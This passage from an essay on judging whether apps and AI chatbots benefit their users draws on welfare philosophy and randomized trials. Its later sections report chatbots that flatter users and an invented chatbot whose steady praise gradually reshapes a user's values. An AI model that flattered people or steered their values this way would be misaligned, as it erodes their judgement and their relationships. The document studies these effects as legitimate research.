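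They gave a random selection of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. Most people could give themselves extra time when they reached a limit, but many had to wait between 2 and 20 minutes for it. Nobody paid them to set limits. Over 12 weeks, people with the tool spent 22 minutes a day less on the six apps than people without it, a reduction of 16 per cent.

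In a separate random draw, the researchers offered about a quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group used the apps for 56 minutes a day less while the payments lasted, 19 minutes a day less in the following three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. Allcott and colleagues take this as evidence of habit, meaning that using the apps now makes people use them more later.

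For their main estimate, they start with the first three weeks, when the limits reduced use by 24 minutes a day, and assume that the limits completely removed people's self-control problems. They then add the effect of habit. In their model, an extra minute of use a day in one three-week period adds about 0.34 minutes a day in the next and 0.10 in the one after. If people kept their use down for long enough, their habit would weaken too, roughly doubling the reduction to 48 minutes a day. They conclude that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of the time people spend on these apps.

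Unlike the 16 per cent, which was observed, the 31 per cent is a projection. If the model were right about habit, the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have lost motivation, or that habits respond differently to limits and payments. The projection also depends on a straight-line relationship between the cost of using the apps and how much people use them.

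Other features of the study could have made the estimate too low or too high. People could override the limits, so the limits probably didn't remove every self-control problem, and the true share may be higher. But the surveys guided participants through setting limits, and just offering them the tool might have had less effect. The participants were also volunteers in the early months of the coronavirus pandemic. The estimate covers six apps rather than all phone use, and about half of the time the limits saved went to other apps on the same phone.

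Unwanted time also doesn't measure how much harm the apps did. The payments improved an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. The limits improved it by 0.04, an effect that could easily be due to chance. Allcott and colleagues say they can't fully calculate the effect on welfare because they don't know what would happen after a longer period of lower use. People might gain peace of mind, or they might miss their friends online. A later section covers experiments that measure more of these effects by having people give up a technology altogether.

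### Is it paternalistic to call this a failure of self-control?

Some people would object that a person who spends the evening on YouTube chose to, and that an economist has no right to call her choice a failure. Her earlier plan might have been too strict. If she decided on Sunday to spend ten minutes a day on messages, she may have forgotten how much she enjoys talking to her sister.

Allcott and colleagues can reply that the participants themselves wanted to use the apps less. Without being paid to, 78 per cent set limits tight enough to reduce their usual use and kept them until the last weeks of the study. On average, participants with the tool would give up $4.20 to keep it for another three weeks. Someone who saw no reason to restrain herself later would have preferred the money. The policy brief *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) recommends that policymakers consider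 ways to help people follow their own long-run preferences, which is different from telling everyone how long to spend online.

This is a good reply to the charge that the researchers imposed their own values, though it doesn't apply to everyone. About 42 per cent of those with the tool would not give up any money to keep it. Some people may also have set limits because the survey encouraged them to. Allcott and colleagues answer that participants kept their limits for weeks without further encouragement, and that people who set tighter limits tended to report more signs of addiction.

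Why people overrode their limits is less clear. Following the limits strictly would have cut use by about 53 minutes a day across all the apps on their phones. The actual reduction was much smaller, mainly because people gave themselves extra time. Some were probably giving in to temptation. Others may have had a good reason to continue that they hadn't foreseen, such as a sister who needed to talk. Kleinberg and colleagues' model can't represent a plan that was mistaken in this way, because it treats the deliberate self's preferences as the person's real ones.

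## When a person's considered judgement is evidence of benefit

Most people would side with the deliberate self, at least about potato chips, but it is hard to say why its preference should be the one that counts. Both selves belong to the same person, and the impulsive one may enjoy the chips. Philosophers have several explanations of why a considered judgement might have more authority than an impulse. They also disagree about whether being glad of something is part of benefiting from it or only a sign of having benefited.

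### Wanting to want something else

Harry Frankfurt proposed one explanation in a 1971 paper on free will, starting from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, and a second-order desire as a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who would like to feel an addict's craving so that he can understand his patients, but doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug.

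Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves the drug but also wants to stay off it, and he wants to act on the second desire. When he gives in to the craving, he can truthfully say that he took the drug against his will. Frankfurt contrasts him with what he calls a wanton. According to the notes on Frankfurt at Pomona College, a wanton can also have conflicting desires but has no preference about which one he acts on.

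If Ruth asks the chatbot every night whether she was right to resign, and wishes she could stop giving in to the urge to ask, she resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict. Her visits then don't show which desires she wants to act on, only which ones she does act on. Frankfurt was explaining free will, though, and we need a further argument to show that acting on the desires we want to act on is good for us. Ruth may wish she needed no reassurance only because her father thought that asking for help was weak. We could ask whether she wants to have that wish, but her father may have influenced that answer too, and the question gives her no new facts about her situation.

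### What she would want if she knew more

Richard Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", the "whole process of confronting desires with relevant information" (quoted in Murphy 1999). The person goes over the established facts clearly and repeatedly, and sees which desires remain. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman 1988) repeats Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with a job offer in Los Angeles, who should ask himself whether he would prefer the new job after this process. Ruth's wish to need no reassurance would fail Brandt's test if it faded once she saw where it came from and how it had kept her from calling her friends.

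In Peter Railton's version, a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he were fully and vividly informed and made no errors of reasoning (quoted in Loeb 1995). Railton imagines Lonnie, a dehydrated traveller who longs for milk. Milk is hard to digest and would make him feel worse, so an informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. The distinction between the informed self and the actual self matters because they have different needs. A fully informed Ruth would have no use for a careers adviser, but she would probably want the actual Ruth to see one. Rosati (1995) calls such theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts.

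Sumner (1996), in *Welfare, happiness, and ethics*, connects welfare with happiness or satisfaction with one's life, and rejects desire as its basis. He adds that the satisfaction must be informed and autonomous. Hawkins (2015), in *Well-Being*, lists as a standard case a happy husband whose wife is deceiving him. On Sumner's view, this husband is not doing as well as he thinks if the truth would spoil his satisfaction. But Sumner doesn't require full information. He holds that people should decide for themselves how much their lack of it matters. *Authentic Happiness*, a 2010 article on his theory, objects that his conditions of authenticity lead to an extreme form of subjectivism. If a husband sincerely doesn't care whether his marriage is a sham, it is hard to explain on Sumner's theory why the deception harms him.

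The autonomy condition is meant to exclude satisfaction that rests on values implanted by manipulation or indoctrination. The usual survey question doesn't check for either condition. As the Happier Lives Institute describes it, researchers ask people to rate how satisfied they are with their lives nowadays from 0 to 10.

### Benefits that don't depend on approval

Hedonists think these theories are wrong about what benefit consists in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, hedonism is the view that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. On this view, if Ruth has had more pleasure and less pain since March than she would have had otherwise, the conversation was good for her even if she condemns it. Objective-list theories hold that things such as knowledge and friendship are good for people, and not merely because people enjoy or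 want them. On these theories, if the chatbot led Ruth to lose two close friendships, it harmed her in that respect even if she is glad they ended.

Each view has a well-known difficulty. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give someone any experiences they liked for the rest of their life, while they believed everything was real. Many people would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels. Critics of objective lists say it is élitist to tell people that something is good for them when they neither want nor enjoy it. A hybrid theory avoids this objection by counting an item on the list only if the person enjoys or wants it.

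Informed-desire accounts also face a hard case, made famous by John Rawls. A brilliant mathematician who knows all her options develops an overriding desire to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. On these accounts, counting grass is the best life for her. Anyone who finds that absurd probably thinks that some things are worth wanting and that desire should follow them. Aristotle held this view, and it plausibly describes how people think about their own lives. Ruth, for example, doesn't think that her approval is what makes sleeping properly good.

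A researcher can use Ruth's judgement as evidence without settling this dispute. David Enoch, in a passage in the discussion of gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, points out that we have a reason to charge a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct. Enoch uses this against philosophers who think that informed desires make things good, since they then have to explain why the desires must be informed. The comparison also helps with measurement, because if we treat Ruth's endorsement as a reading of something else, such as her pleasure, her friendships or how well her life suits her, we can ask when the reading is likely to be wrong.

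### Making do with too little

A person's considered judgement can be wrong because she has stopped wanting what she can't have. Elster's *Sour grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If welfare is getting what you want, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, even though he thinks they are sour only because he is sure he can't have them. Elster calls wants of this kind adaptive preferences. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, he means wants formed by an unconscious process that relieves the pain of wanting what you can't have, whether or not the person is badly off by any outside standard.

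Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum are mainly concerned with people living in deprivation. Nussbaum's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* describes women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, in India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They knew no other way of living, and they didn't think of themselves as malnourished or their conditions as unhealthy. After a government programme came to their village to raise awareness, the women demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local authorities, and they began to keep flies off their food. They were much less contented than before, but they were happy with the improvements and wouldn't have gone back.

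In a survey, the women would have reported more satisfaction before the programme than after it. Nussbaum concludes that we can't treat every existing preference as equally good evidence, but she also rejects ignoring what people want, which she calls platonism. She thinks it matters that the women approve of the change. She begins from a list of central capabilities that everyone should have, rather than from preferences alone, and argues that the list largely agrees with what informed people would want.

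Someone who thinks endorsement is central to welfare can reply that these women had never endorsed their condition in the relevant sense, because they hadn't compared it with a better one. Another woman in the chapter, Jayamma, accepted lower pay than men for heavier work at a brick kiln because she took it for granted that nothing would change. She might still have taken equal pay if it had been offered. The reply works if the preference disappears once a real alternative is available. If the preference has lasted so long that it survives the offer, someone who holds this view must either accept it or, like Sumner, ask how the person came to have it.

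A lonely man who says that a chatbot is all the company he needs might have stopped wanting human company because he can't get it, like the fox who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour. We would learn more by asking him again after he had spent some evenings with people he liked than by asking after six more months, when he would be more used to being alone.

### A judge with new values

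The village women approved of their new lives partly because they had come to care about different things. L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience suggests that this is a general problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, such an experience changes people's core preferences and teaches them what something is like, which they couldn't have learned any other way. Having a child often does both, while tasting an unfamiliar food usually only teaches people what it tastes like.

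Paul (2015) argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* that a choice about having children isn't rational if it rests on imagining what parenthood will be like. Asking people who have already made such a choice doesn't tell us whether it is good from the standpoint of someone who hasn't, as the page for Paul's interview at Preposterous Universe points out. A parent who says she is glad she had a child has priorities that formed around that child.

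Several philosophers think Paul exaggerates how little we can know in advance. In *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015), Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa argue that people can estimate the value of an experience they have never had. Elizabeth Harman points out that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling has some idea of parenthood. Paul replies that if she learned enough from caring for the sibling, then that was the transformative experience. Sarah Moss defends a version of Paul's claim by asking whose testimony applies to us. In her example, half of the people who go through childbirth call it miraculous, but only 10 per cent of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who doesn't know whether she will decline one can't simply assume that her own chance of finding childbirth miraculous is 50 per cent. The same caution applies to a survey in which most users of a chatbot say it helped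 them.

The replies concern what people can predict. Even if Ruth had predicted everything accurately in March, she would still have to decide which values to judge by if hers have changed since. Suppose she cared most about financial security then and cares most about her free time now. She knows more about the new job in September, but this doesn't make free time more important than security. A researcher could ask her to judge the conversation twice, once by each standard. If the answers agree, the change in her values doesn't affect the result. If they disagree, the researcher should report both, because their average has no obvious meaning.

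### How much does she need to know?

Informed-desire theories also depend on a person who doesn't exist. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach unworkable. To rank all the lives open to her, the informed Ruth would have to know what each is like, and some lives may be impossible to understand without living them. In gwern's outline of the argument, Sobel considers two ways she might learn this. She could live them one after another, but what she learned in the earlier lives would change how she experienced the later ones. Someone who has been rich can't experience a sheltered life as a person who knows nothing else does. Or she could forget each life before starting the next, but then she might end up with contradictory verdicts and no clear way to reconcile them.

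Rosati doubts that one person could take up all these perspectives and still have authority over the person she began as. Loeb adds the practical objection that learning enough would take lifetimes. Sobel suggests that someone who knew that much might find our actual lives so poor that she would wish us dead.

These objections are strongest against the claim that full information defines a person's good. Gwern replies that Sobel requires a judge who never makes a mistake, and that no way of judging lives could meet that standard. Murphy thinks a theory that required less information might escape the objections. Ruth only has to judge one conversation. For that, she would need to know about the April bonus, how long people in her trade usually take to find work, what her old friend would have advised, and what the chatbot actually wrote.

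This makes the task possible, but someone has to decide which facts are relevant. A researcher who reminds Ruth of the lost bonus but doesn't mention her sleep will probably get a harsher judgement from her. Sumner's approach suggests a partial remedy. The researcher can tell Ruth what kinds of information are available and let her ask for what matters to her.

### When the AI helped to form the judgement

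All these difficulties get worse if the chatbot supplied the standards the person now uses to judge it. In another invented case, Daniel teaches at a secondary school, coaches its football team on Saturdays and sees two old friends most weeks. In January he begins talking to a chatbot every evening. When he complains about an obligation, it praises him for knowing his limits, and when he mentions enjoying a match, it asks whether he was really doing it for himself. It never tells him to give anything up. By September he has stopped coaching, sees his friends every other month and spends his free time writing a novel. He says the conversations taught him to stop living for other people, and he rates them 9 out of 10.

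Perhaps Daniel had been overcommitted for years and the chatbot helped him notice. Or perhaps he liked being praised, and eight months of praise led him to see his friends as a burden. He might give the same 9 in either case. No single evening stands out as the moment his values changed, so nobody could have asked him beforehand whether he agreed to the change. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes love similarly, as a series of small steps that can add up to a transformation even though no single step is transformative.

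His approval is evidence of a good change only if people approve more often after good changes than after bad ones. Suppose the two kinds are equally common, and that 90 per cent of people approve after a good change and 30 per cent after a bad one. Then:

P(good change, given approval) = 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.30) = 75 per cent

If the conversations also persuade people to approve of bad changes, so that 85 per cent of them do, the figure falls to 51 per cent, and we would have learned almost nothing by asking. The same problem occurs with human influence. Nussbaum's critics ask whether feminists who challenge women's existing preferences are just brainwashing them, and we can't tell from the women's later approval alone. It helps to know that the women also started washing more often and keeping flies off their food, since hygiene protects people from disease whether or not they approve of it.

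**The earlier self's view.** A researcher could have asked Daniel in January what he valued and which changes he would welcome, and the chatbot would not have influenced his answers. But if the earlier self could veto any change, hardly anyone could learn that they had been wrong about what mattered. Nussbaum describes Vasanti, who stayed for years in an abusive marriage because she thought abuse was part of a woman's lot. After she left, she helped other battered women report their cases to the police. It would be perverse to reject her later view because her earlier self would have disagreed with it.

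It would be better to ask the earlier self how he would accept having his mind changed. Daniel couldn't have known in January whether he would enjoy writing a novel, but he could have said whether he was willing to be swayed by new experiences, good arguments or constant praise. If he accepted the first two and rejected the third, his transcripts would show whether the chatbot had kept to those terms.

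**Approval after disclosure.** The researcher could also show Daniel how the chatbot replied to him. Suppose it praised 46 of his 50 complaints about other people and only 3 of his 40 remarks about enjoying their company. If he still approves after seeing this, his approval has survived something like Brandt's test, applied to facts about where that approval came from. Chatbots are unusually suitable for this test because their conversations leave a written record, and few people have such a record of how their parents influenced them.

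But Daniel would judge the record by his new values, and might answer that the chatbot praised his complaints because they were right. He could also overreact by abandoning a change that suited him because he resented being steered. Flattery can lead someone to a correct conclusion, so disclosure is most informative when the researcher asks him to explain his answer and checks whether he gives reasons that don't depend on the chatbot's praise.

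**Stability after a break.** If nightly praise is sustaining Daniel's approval of the change, his approval should weaken once he stops using the chatbot for a couple of months. *Values, Agency, and Welfare* (Raibley, 2013) discusses an approach on which it is good for people to realise goals with which they strongly and stably identify, and a break is one way to check that stability. But a mistaken change can last because it has become hard to reverse. If the school has found another coach and his friends have stopped calling, Daniel has a reason to decide that he never needed them. A good change may also fade if it needs support, as a new habit of exercise often does. The break would be a better test if he spent part of it with his friends.

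The three tests fail in different circumstances, so passing all of them is stronger evidence than passing any one. None is fully independent of the chatbot, since even a plan Daniel made in January would need interpreting in September. I would not rely on them without also checking things other than his opinion, such as how he sleeps, whether he has anyone to call in a crisis and whether he is writing the novel. Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations, discussed in a later section, defines disempowerment partly by people's authentic values, and Daniel's case shows how hard these can be to identify.

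Another experiment could test how reliable approval is in general as evidence of benefit. Researchers could randomly assign people to chatbots that slightly encouraged either more social commitments or fewer, with safeguards and full disclosure afterwards. If each group changed in the direction its chatbot encouraged, and both approved of the change equally, approval would be a poor guide to which change was better. This wouldn't settle Daniel's case, because each change might suit some people.

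### Should an assistant aim at preferences at all?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) goes further and questions developers' usual view that an AI system is well designed if it satisfies people's preferences. It argues that preferences aren't basic, because they change and because people construct them from their values and reasons in a particular situation. When someone changes her mind because she has learned something, an AI could aim at what she would want if she were better informed. But when her values change, her later preferences may be no better informed or more rational than the earlier ones.

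An AI that satisfies her current preferences then risks shifting them in undesirable ways. Combining the preferences of her past, present and future selves doesn't solve this, since nobody knows how much weight to give each, and it treats her as a collection of moments instead of one person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant would be unsure what she wants, help her make an informed choice when options are hard to compare, and respect other people's interests. It would also let her values change in acceptable ways without manipulating them. It might have asked Daniel what he would miss about coaching.

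They still see a use for ratings in narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip. People usually know how to weigh one consideration against another in these tasks, so a score can represent what they want. They also point out that raters in RLHF generally judge whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful, so the ratings are better evidence of a standard for good replies than of what the raters want for themselves.

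A defender of preferences could answer that Daniel's views about how he is willing to be influenced are preferences too, and that an assistant could give them priority over his nightly wish for praise. This would keep preferences as the target and use Frankfurt's distinction to rank them, but it would not resolve the case in which those views also change.

The proposal is also hard to apply because an assistant must distinguish acceptable changes in someone's values from unacceptable ones, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious how. They want the people affected to negotiate the standards. Those people would have to rely on their own considered judgements, so the proposal would still depend on endorsement, though of rules for assistants. I think this is an improvement because people can discuss a rule against flattery before an assistant has flattered them, and they can hear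 from others who have used a different rule.

### When to trust the later judgement more

Ruth's September judgement deserves more weight than her March rating as a judgement of the consequences if she has since learned something about them, such as what happened to her pay and what she would probably have done without the chatbot. It does not deserve more weight just because she made it later.

She must also be able to judge the alternatives fairly. Someone who has given up hope of anything better may approve of an outcome that gives them very little, and someone who can't undo a decision has a motive to be glad of it. If her values have changed, her approval is more convincing when the conversation also looks good by her earlier standards, or when she had said beforehand that she would accept such a change. Her approval should also last after she rereads what the chatbot wrote and after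 she spends some time without using the chatbot.

A later judgement can be worse evidence than an immediate one if the chatbot has been interpreting events for the user in the meantime. By September, Ruth had seen the consequences of resigning for herself and had a new job to compare with the old one, so she was better placed to judge than when she gave five out of five in March. But if she spent most nights of those eleven weeks asking the same chatbot whether she had been right, and it kept reassuring her, her approval in September is partly a result of that reassurance. A researcher should find out how often she asked before treating her later answer as independent evidence.

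## Trials that follow AI users for weeks

A chatbot can influence how a person later judges it, so it helps to start measuring early. Several research teams have randomly assigned people to different versions of an AI and questioned them at the end of a conversation and again days or weeks later. Because the ratings and the later outcomes come from the same people, we can check whether the version people liked more also left them better off.

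### A chatbot that tries to make friends

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed of these trials, which tested what happens when an AI tries to form a relationship with its user. The paper defines a relationship-seeking AI as one that jokes, expresses emotion, talks as if it had life experiences and shows interest in the user, and a relationship-avoiding AI as one that is cold and formal.

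They used a steering vector to make the AI warmer or colder, rather than instructions, because users can often override instructions by asking a chatbot to change its manner. A language model internally represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. The researchers collected thousands of pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding, and used them to train another list of numbers, the steering vector. Adding this vector to the model's own numbers makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it makes them less likely. They produced five versions of Llama 3.1, with the vector applied at strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

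The vector also changed how much the model flattered people. As its strength increased from −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used, scores on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9 per cent to 88.6 per cent. People who preferred a warmer version may therefore have done so partly because it agreed with them more.

The trial began with 2,028 adults, chosen to match the UK population in age, gender and race. Random assignment determined which version of the AI each person got, whether they discussed their emotional life or debated UK policy, and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations. Participants talked to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. After each conversation they rated how engaging, likeable and helpful it was, and every Friday they answered questions about their attachment to it. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91 per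 cent were still taking part on the last day.

The table compares people who had either relationship-seeking version with people who had either relationship-avoiding version. Differences are in points out of 100, except for the two health measures.

| Measure | When people answered | Difference | Clearly more than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaging | After each conversation | +7.4 | Yes |
| Likeable | After each conversation | +5.4 | Yes |
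| Helpful | After each conversation | +0.2 | No |
| Feeling understood by the AI | Weekly | +10.3 | Yes |
| Sadness that the week's conversations are over | Weekly | +6.0 | Yes |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | After four weeks | +5.8 | Yes |
| Emotional health | After four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations | No |
| Social health | After four weeks | 0.04 standard deviations | No |

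The gap in engagement narrowed over the month, which the average doesn't show. People rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones after the first conversation, but only 4 points more after the twentieth. Ratings fell by 0.17 of a point per conversation for the relationship-seeking versions and rose by 0.19 for the relationship-avoiding ones, as people tired of the former and got used to the latter.

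A developer who compared the versions after one conversation would have overestimated how much more engaging people would find the warm ones later. She would still have been right that the warm ones were more engaging, since people found them so even in the fourth week. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the difference would have disappeared after about eleven more conversations, but the trial didn't run long enough to test this.

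Ratings were highest at a strength of 0.5 and lower at 1, the warmest version. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same scale. The typical 2025 model scored 0.28, a little over halfway from neutral to the highest-rated strength.

Conversations about emotions also became less appealing. At first, people liked the AI 3.9 points more if they discussed their emotions than if they debated policy. This advantage shrank over the month, and on average they found the emotional conversations 4.3 points less helpful. Letting the AI remember earlier conversations made no difference to any of these ratings.

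### Is this wanting without liking?

Kirk and colleagues interpret their results by distinguishing wanting from liking. They measure liking by how engaging and likeable people rated the AI. Their main measure of wanting is agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." Agreement rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions. It rose faster for the more relationship-seeking versions, even as people found those versions less engaging over time. If sadness is a good measure of wanting, people came to want the AI more while liking it less.

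The timing of the rise is a reason for doubt, because most of it came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI. On the first three Fridays they knew the conversations would resume on Monday, but on the fourth the conversations were over. People could have agreed more strongly because the statement now described a bigger loss, even if they were no more attached than before. This might also explain the steeper rise for the warm versions, since losing an AI for good is sadder for someone who feels close to it.

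Sadness can also come from liking, since someone who is sad at the end of a holiday has usually enjoyed it. Wanting, in Robinson and Berridge's sense of incentive salience, can affect people without their noticing, so a question about sadness might not detect it.

A more direct test would count how often people returned to the chatbot without being asked. The trial couldn't do this because the researchers scheduled the conversations, paid people to have them, and gave them no access at other times. Future researchers could leave the AI available in the evenings, without paying people to use it, and compare the number of visits with the ratings.

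Kirk and colleagues included one test of behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or leave at once. The pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time without earning them more. 44 per cent said goodbye, and they reported more sadness than those who left (65.6 points against 35.9).

Some participants may have said goodbye to the AI only out of politeness. To check this, the researchers used a second study in which 1,506 people had a single session with the AI and answered a follow-up survey a month later. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month of conversations as after one session, which politeness alone wouldn't explain. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies, so the groups may already have differed.

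In the four-week trial, people were not clearly more likely to say goodbye to the warm versions of the AI than to the cold ones. Goodbyes were most common for the moderately warm version but also fairly common for the coldest. After saying goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8 per cent of people felt more negative about it, compared with no more than 3.5 per cent for any other version. After a month with a cold AI, people seem more likely to say goodbye out of curiosity or good manners than out of longing.

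The intention to seek AI companionship is better evidence. The researchers randomly assigned who got a warm version and accounted for what people had intended at the start. A single session had no clear effect on intentions a month later, so changing them seems to take repeated use. The drug studies described earlier suggest that what people say they want partly reflects wanting. But a person might also intend to seek AI companionship because she has thought about it and decided that it helps her.

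The researchers also looked for people whose wanting and liking had diverged. They fitted one line to each person's ratings of the AI over the month and another to their sadness at finishing, and found that 23.0 per cent liked the AI less over time while growing sadder to finish. They call this a sign of dependency. It was more common with the warm versions, which had about one extra case for every 23 people, or one for every 11 when people also discussed their emotions.

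These figures are based only on the direction of each line, so a person whose ratings barely moved could count as showing signs of dependency. Sadness rose for about 68 per cent of all participants, probably in part because of the last Friday, and any of them whose liking fell even slightly would meet the definition. The comparison between warm and cold versions is more informative than the 23 per cent, since everyone went through the last Friday.

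The trial is good evidence that enjoyment can fade while attachment grows. It is weaker evidence of wanting in Robinson and Berridge's sense, because it didn't record what people did when they were free to return. The changes were also modest. Engagement scores for the warm versions fell by about 3 points out of 100 over twenty conversations.

### A better mood, but no better health

Relationship-seeking versions slightly improved people's mood right after a conversation, by 2.5 points on average, though this effect also shrank over the month. To test for longer-lasting effects, Kirk and colleagues gave participants standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being before and after the four weeks, and combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health.

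The estimated difference in emotional health between users of the warm and cold versions was zero, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so even a small effect of 0.1 standard deviations is unlikely. For social health, the interval ran from −0.02 to 0.10. People who found their chatbot more engaging, felt more understood by it and were sadder to lose it were, on average, no healthier as a result.

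This result compares one kind of AI with another, so it doesn't show whether using any of the five versions for four weeks was better than using none. The closest comparison is in the single-session study, where people who debated policy every weekday had better emotional health at the end of the month than people who had only one session. People who discussed their emotions every weekday did not.

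In the four-week trial, which assigned topics at random, emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations lower after a month of emotional conversations than after a month of policy debates. Kirk and colleagues think the emotional conversations may have used up time without doing direct harm. Thinking about their troubles every day may also have made people more likely to mention them on a questionnaire. The trial was meant to imitate the use of general-purpose AI for emotional support, so the result may not apply to AI trained for therapy.

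Four weeks with a warm AI also changed how participants saw AI. They placed the one they used 14.5 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, and their belief that AI systems in general are conscious rose by 4.9 points. If a researcher then asked them whether the conversations had been good for them, some would be judging an AI they had come to see as a friend.

### Three weeks of flattery

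Kirk and colleagues couldn't separate warmth from sycophancy, but *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested sycophancy on its own. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic AI that supported their views, a neutral one that presented several perspectives, a challenging one that questioned them, or no AI. All three AIs used OpenAI's GPT‑4o with the same instructions on tone. Over three weeks, people in the AI groups had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because agreement could do the most damage there.

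After each conversation, people rated the sycophantic AI as more helpful and understanding than the neutral or challenging versions. They also felt better and were more inclined to act on its advice. When analyzed, that advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other versions' advice.

The sycophantic group was less satisfied with its real social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than one from the neutral group about 56 per cent of the time. The groups spent similar amounts of time with other people, so the sycophantic AI seems to have mainly affected how they felt about that time.

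Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the AI raised the standard by which people judged their friends and family. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by the people in their lives than by the AI. In the sycophantic group this gap was only 0.13 points, and the gap statistically accounted for about 41 per cent of the difference in social satisfaction. However, the trial did not randomly assign the size of the gap, so people who were already disappointed in their friends could have produced the same pattern.

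The group without an AI filled in only the first and last surveys, while the researchers measured social satisfaction in between. We therefore can't tell whether the sycophantic AI made people less satisfied than they would have been without an AI, or the neutral AI made them more satisfied. The measure was also exploratory. The sycophantic and neutral groups did not clearly differ on two of the study's main outcomes: how understood people felt by others and how willing they were to admit they might be wrong.

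The choice of comparison group can also affect how harmful flattery appears in other ways. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* found that a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to consider their own part in a conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for a similar effect in another 1,099 people. After one conversation, people who had talked to the sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more, or see that person's side less well, than people who had talked to a neutral AI. The neutral AI was meant to separate the effect of affirming someone from the effect of not challenging them, so some of the harm found in other studies may come from not being challenged.

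Ibrahim and colleagues also tested which AI people would choose. A separate group of 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three unlabelled versions and picked one to continue with. The sycophantic version was picked by 54.6 per cent, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

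This choice is much like the votes that developers use to train models, because people made it after three messages with each version and before they had acted on anything. If the results of the three-week study apply to these 500 people, most of them chose the version that would leave them slightly less satisfied with their friends than the neutral one would, but nobody followed them to check. People who have used all three versions for some weeks might choose differently.

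### Following an AI's advice

These trials mostly measured feelings, but many people ask an AI what they should do. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK government's AI Security Institute that checked whether people took the advice and whether it helped. In July 2025, 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT‑4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed a hobby or interest. Two to three weeks later, about 95 per cent answered a second survey.

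Among people who had discussed a problem, 75.6 per cent said they had followed the AI's advice. The AI also made suggestions to people who had discussed a hobby, and 59.5 per cent of them said they had followed its advice. People followed consequential advice about as often as trivial advice. They were slightly more likely to follow advice if the AI had information about their background and situation (77.7 per cent, compared with 73.6 per cent if it did not). All these figures are self-reported.

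Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored lower on a combined measure of well-being than people who had discussed a hobby. By the second survey, a few weeks later, this difference had gone. An immediate measure of mood would therefore have favoured the hobby conversation, but neither the immediate nor the later results give a reason to prefer the advice.

The second survey also asked people whether the advice had made them feel better. Those who had followed it rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't. The difference was almost exactly the same for advice about a hobby. Following any suggestion may be good for people, or people who are ready to change something may both follow advice and feel better afterwards. Surveying only people who had followed the advice would have made GPT‑4o's counselling look successful.

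Luettgau and colleagues conclude that personal advice from a chatbot offers no measurable psychological advantage over casual conversation. Their comparison supports this, but it doesn't show that the advice did no good. The casual conversations, which were about hobbies, improved people's mood at first, so they were a fairly demanding control. The study also had no group that went without a conversation, so it can't show whether both kinds of conversation helped a little or neither did.

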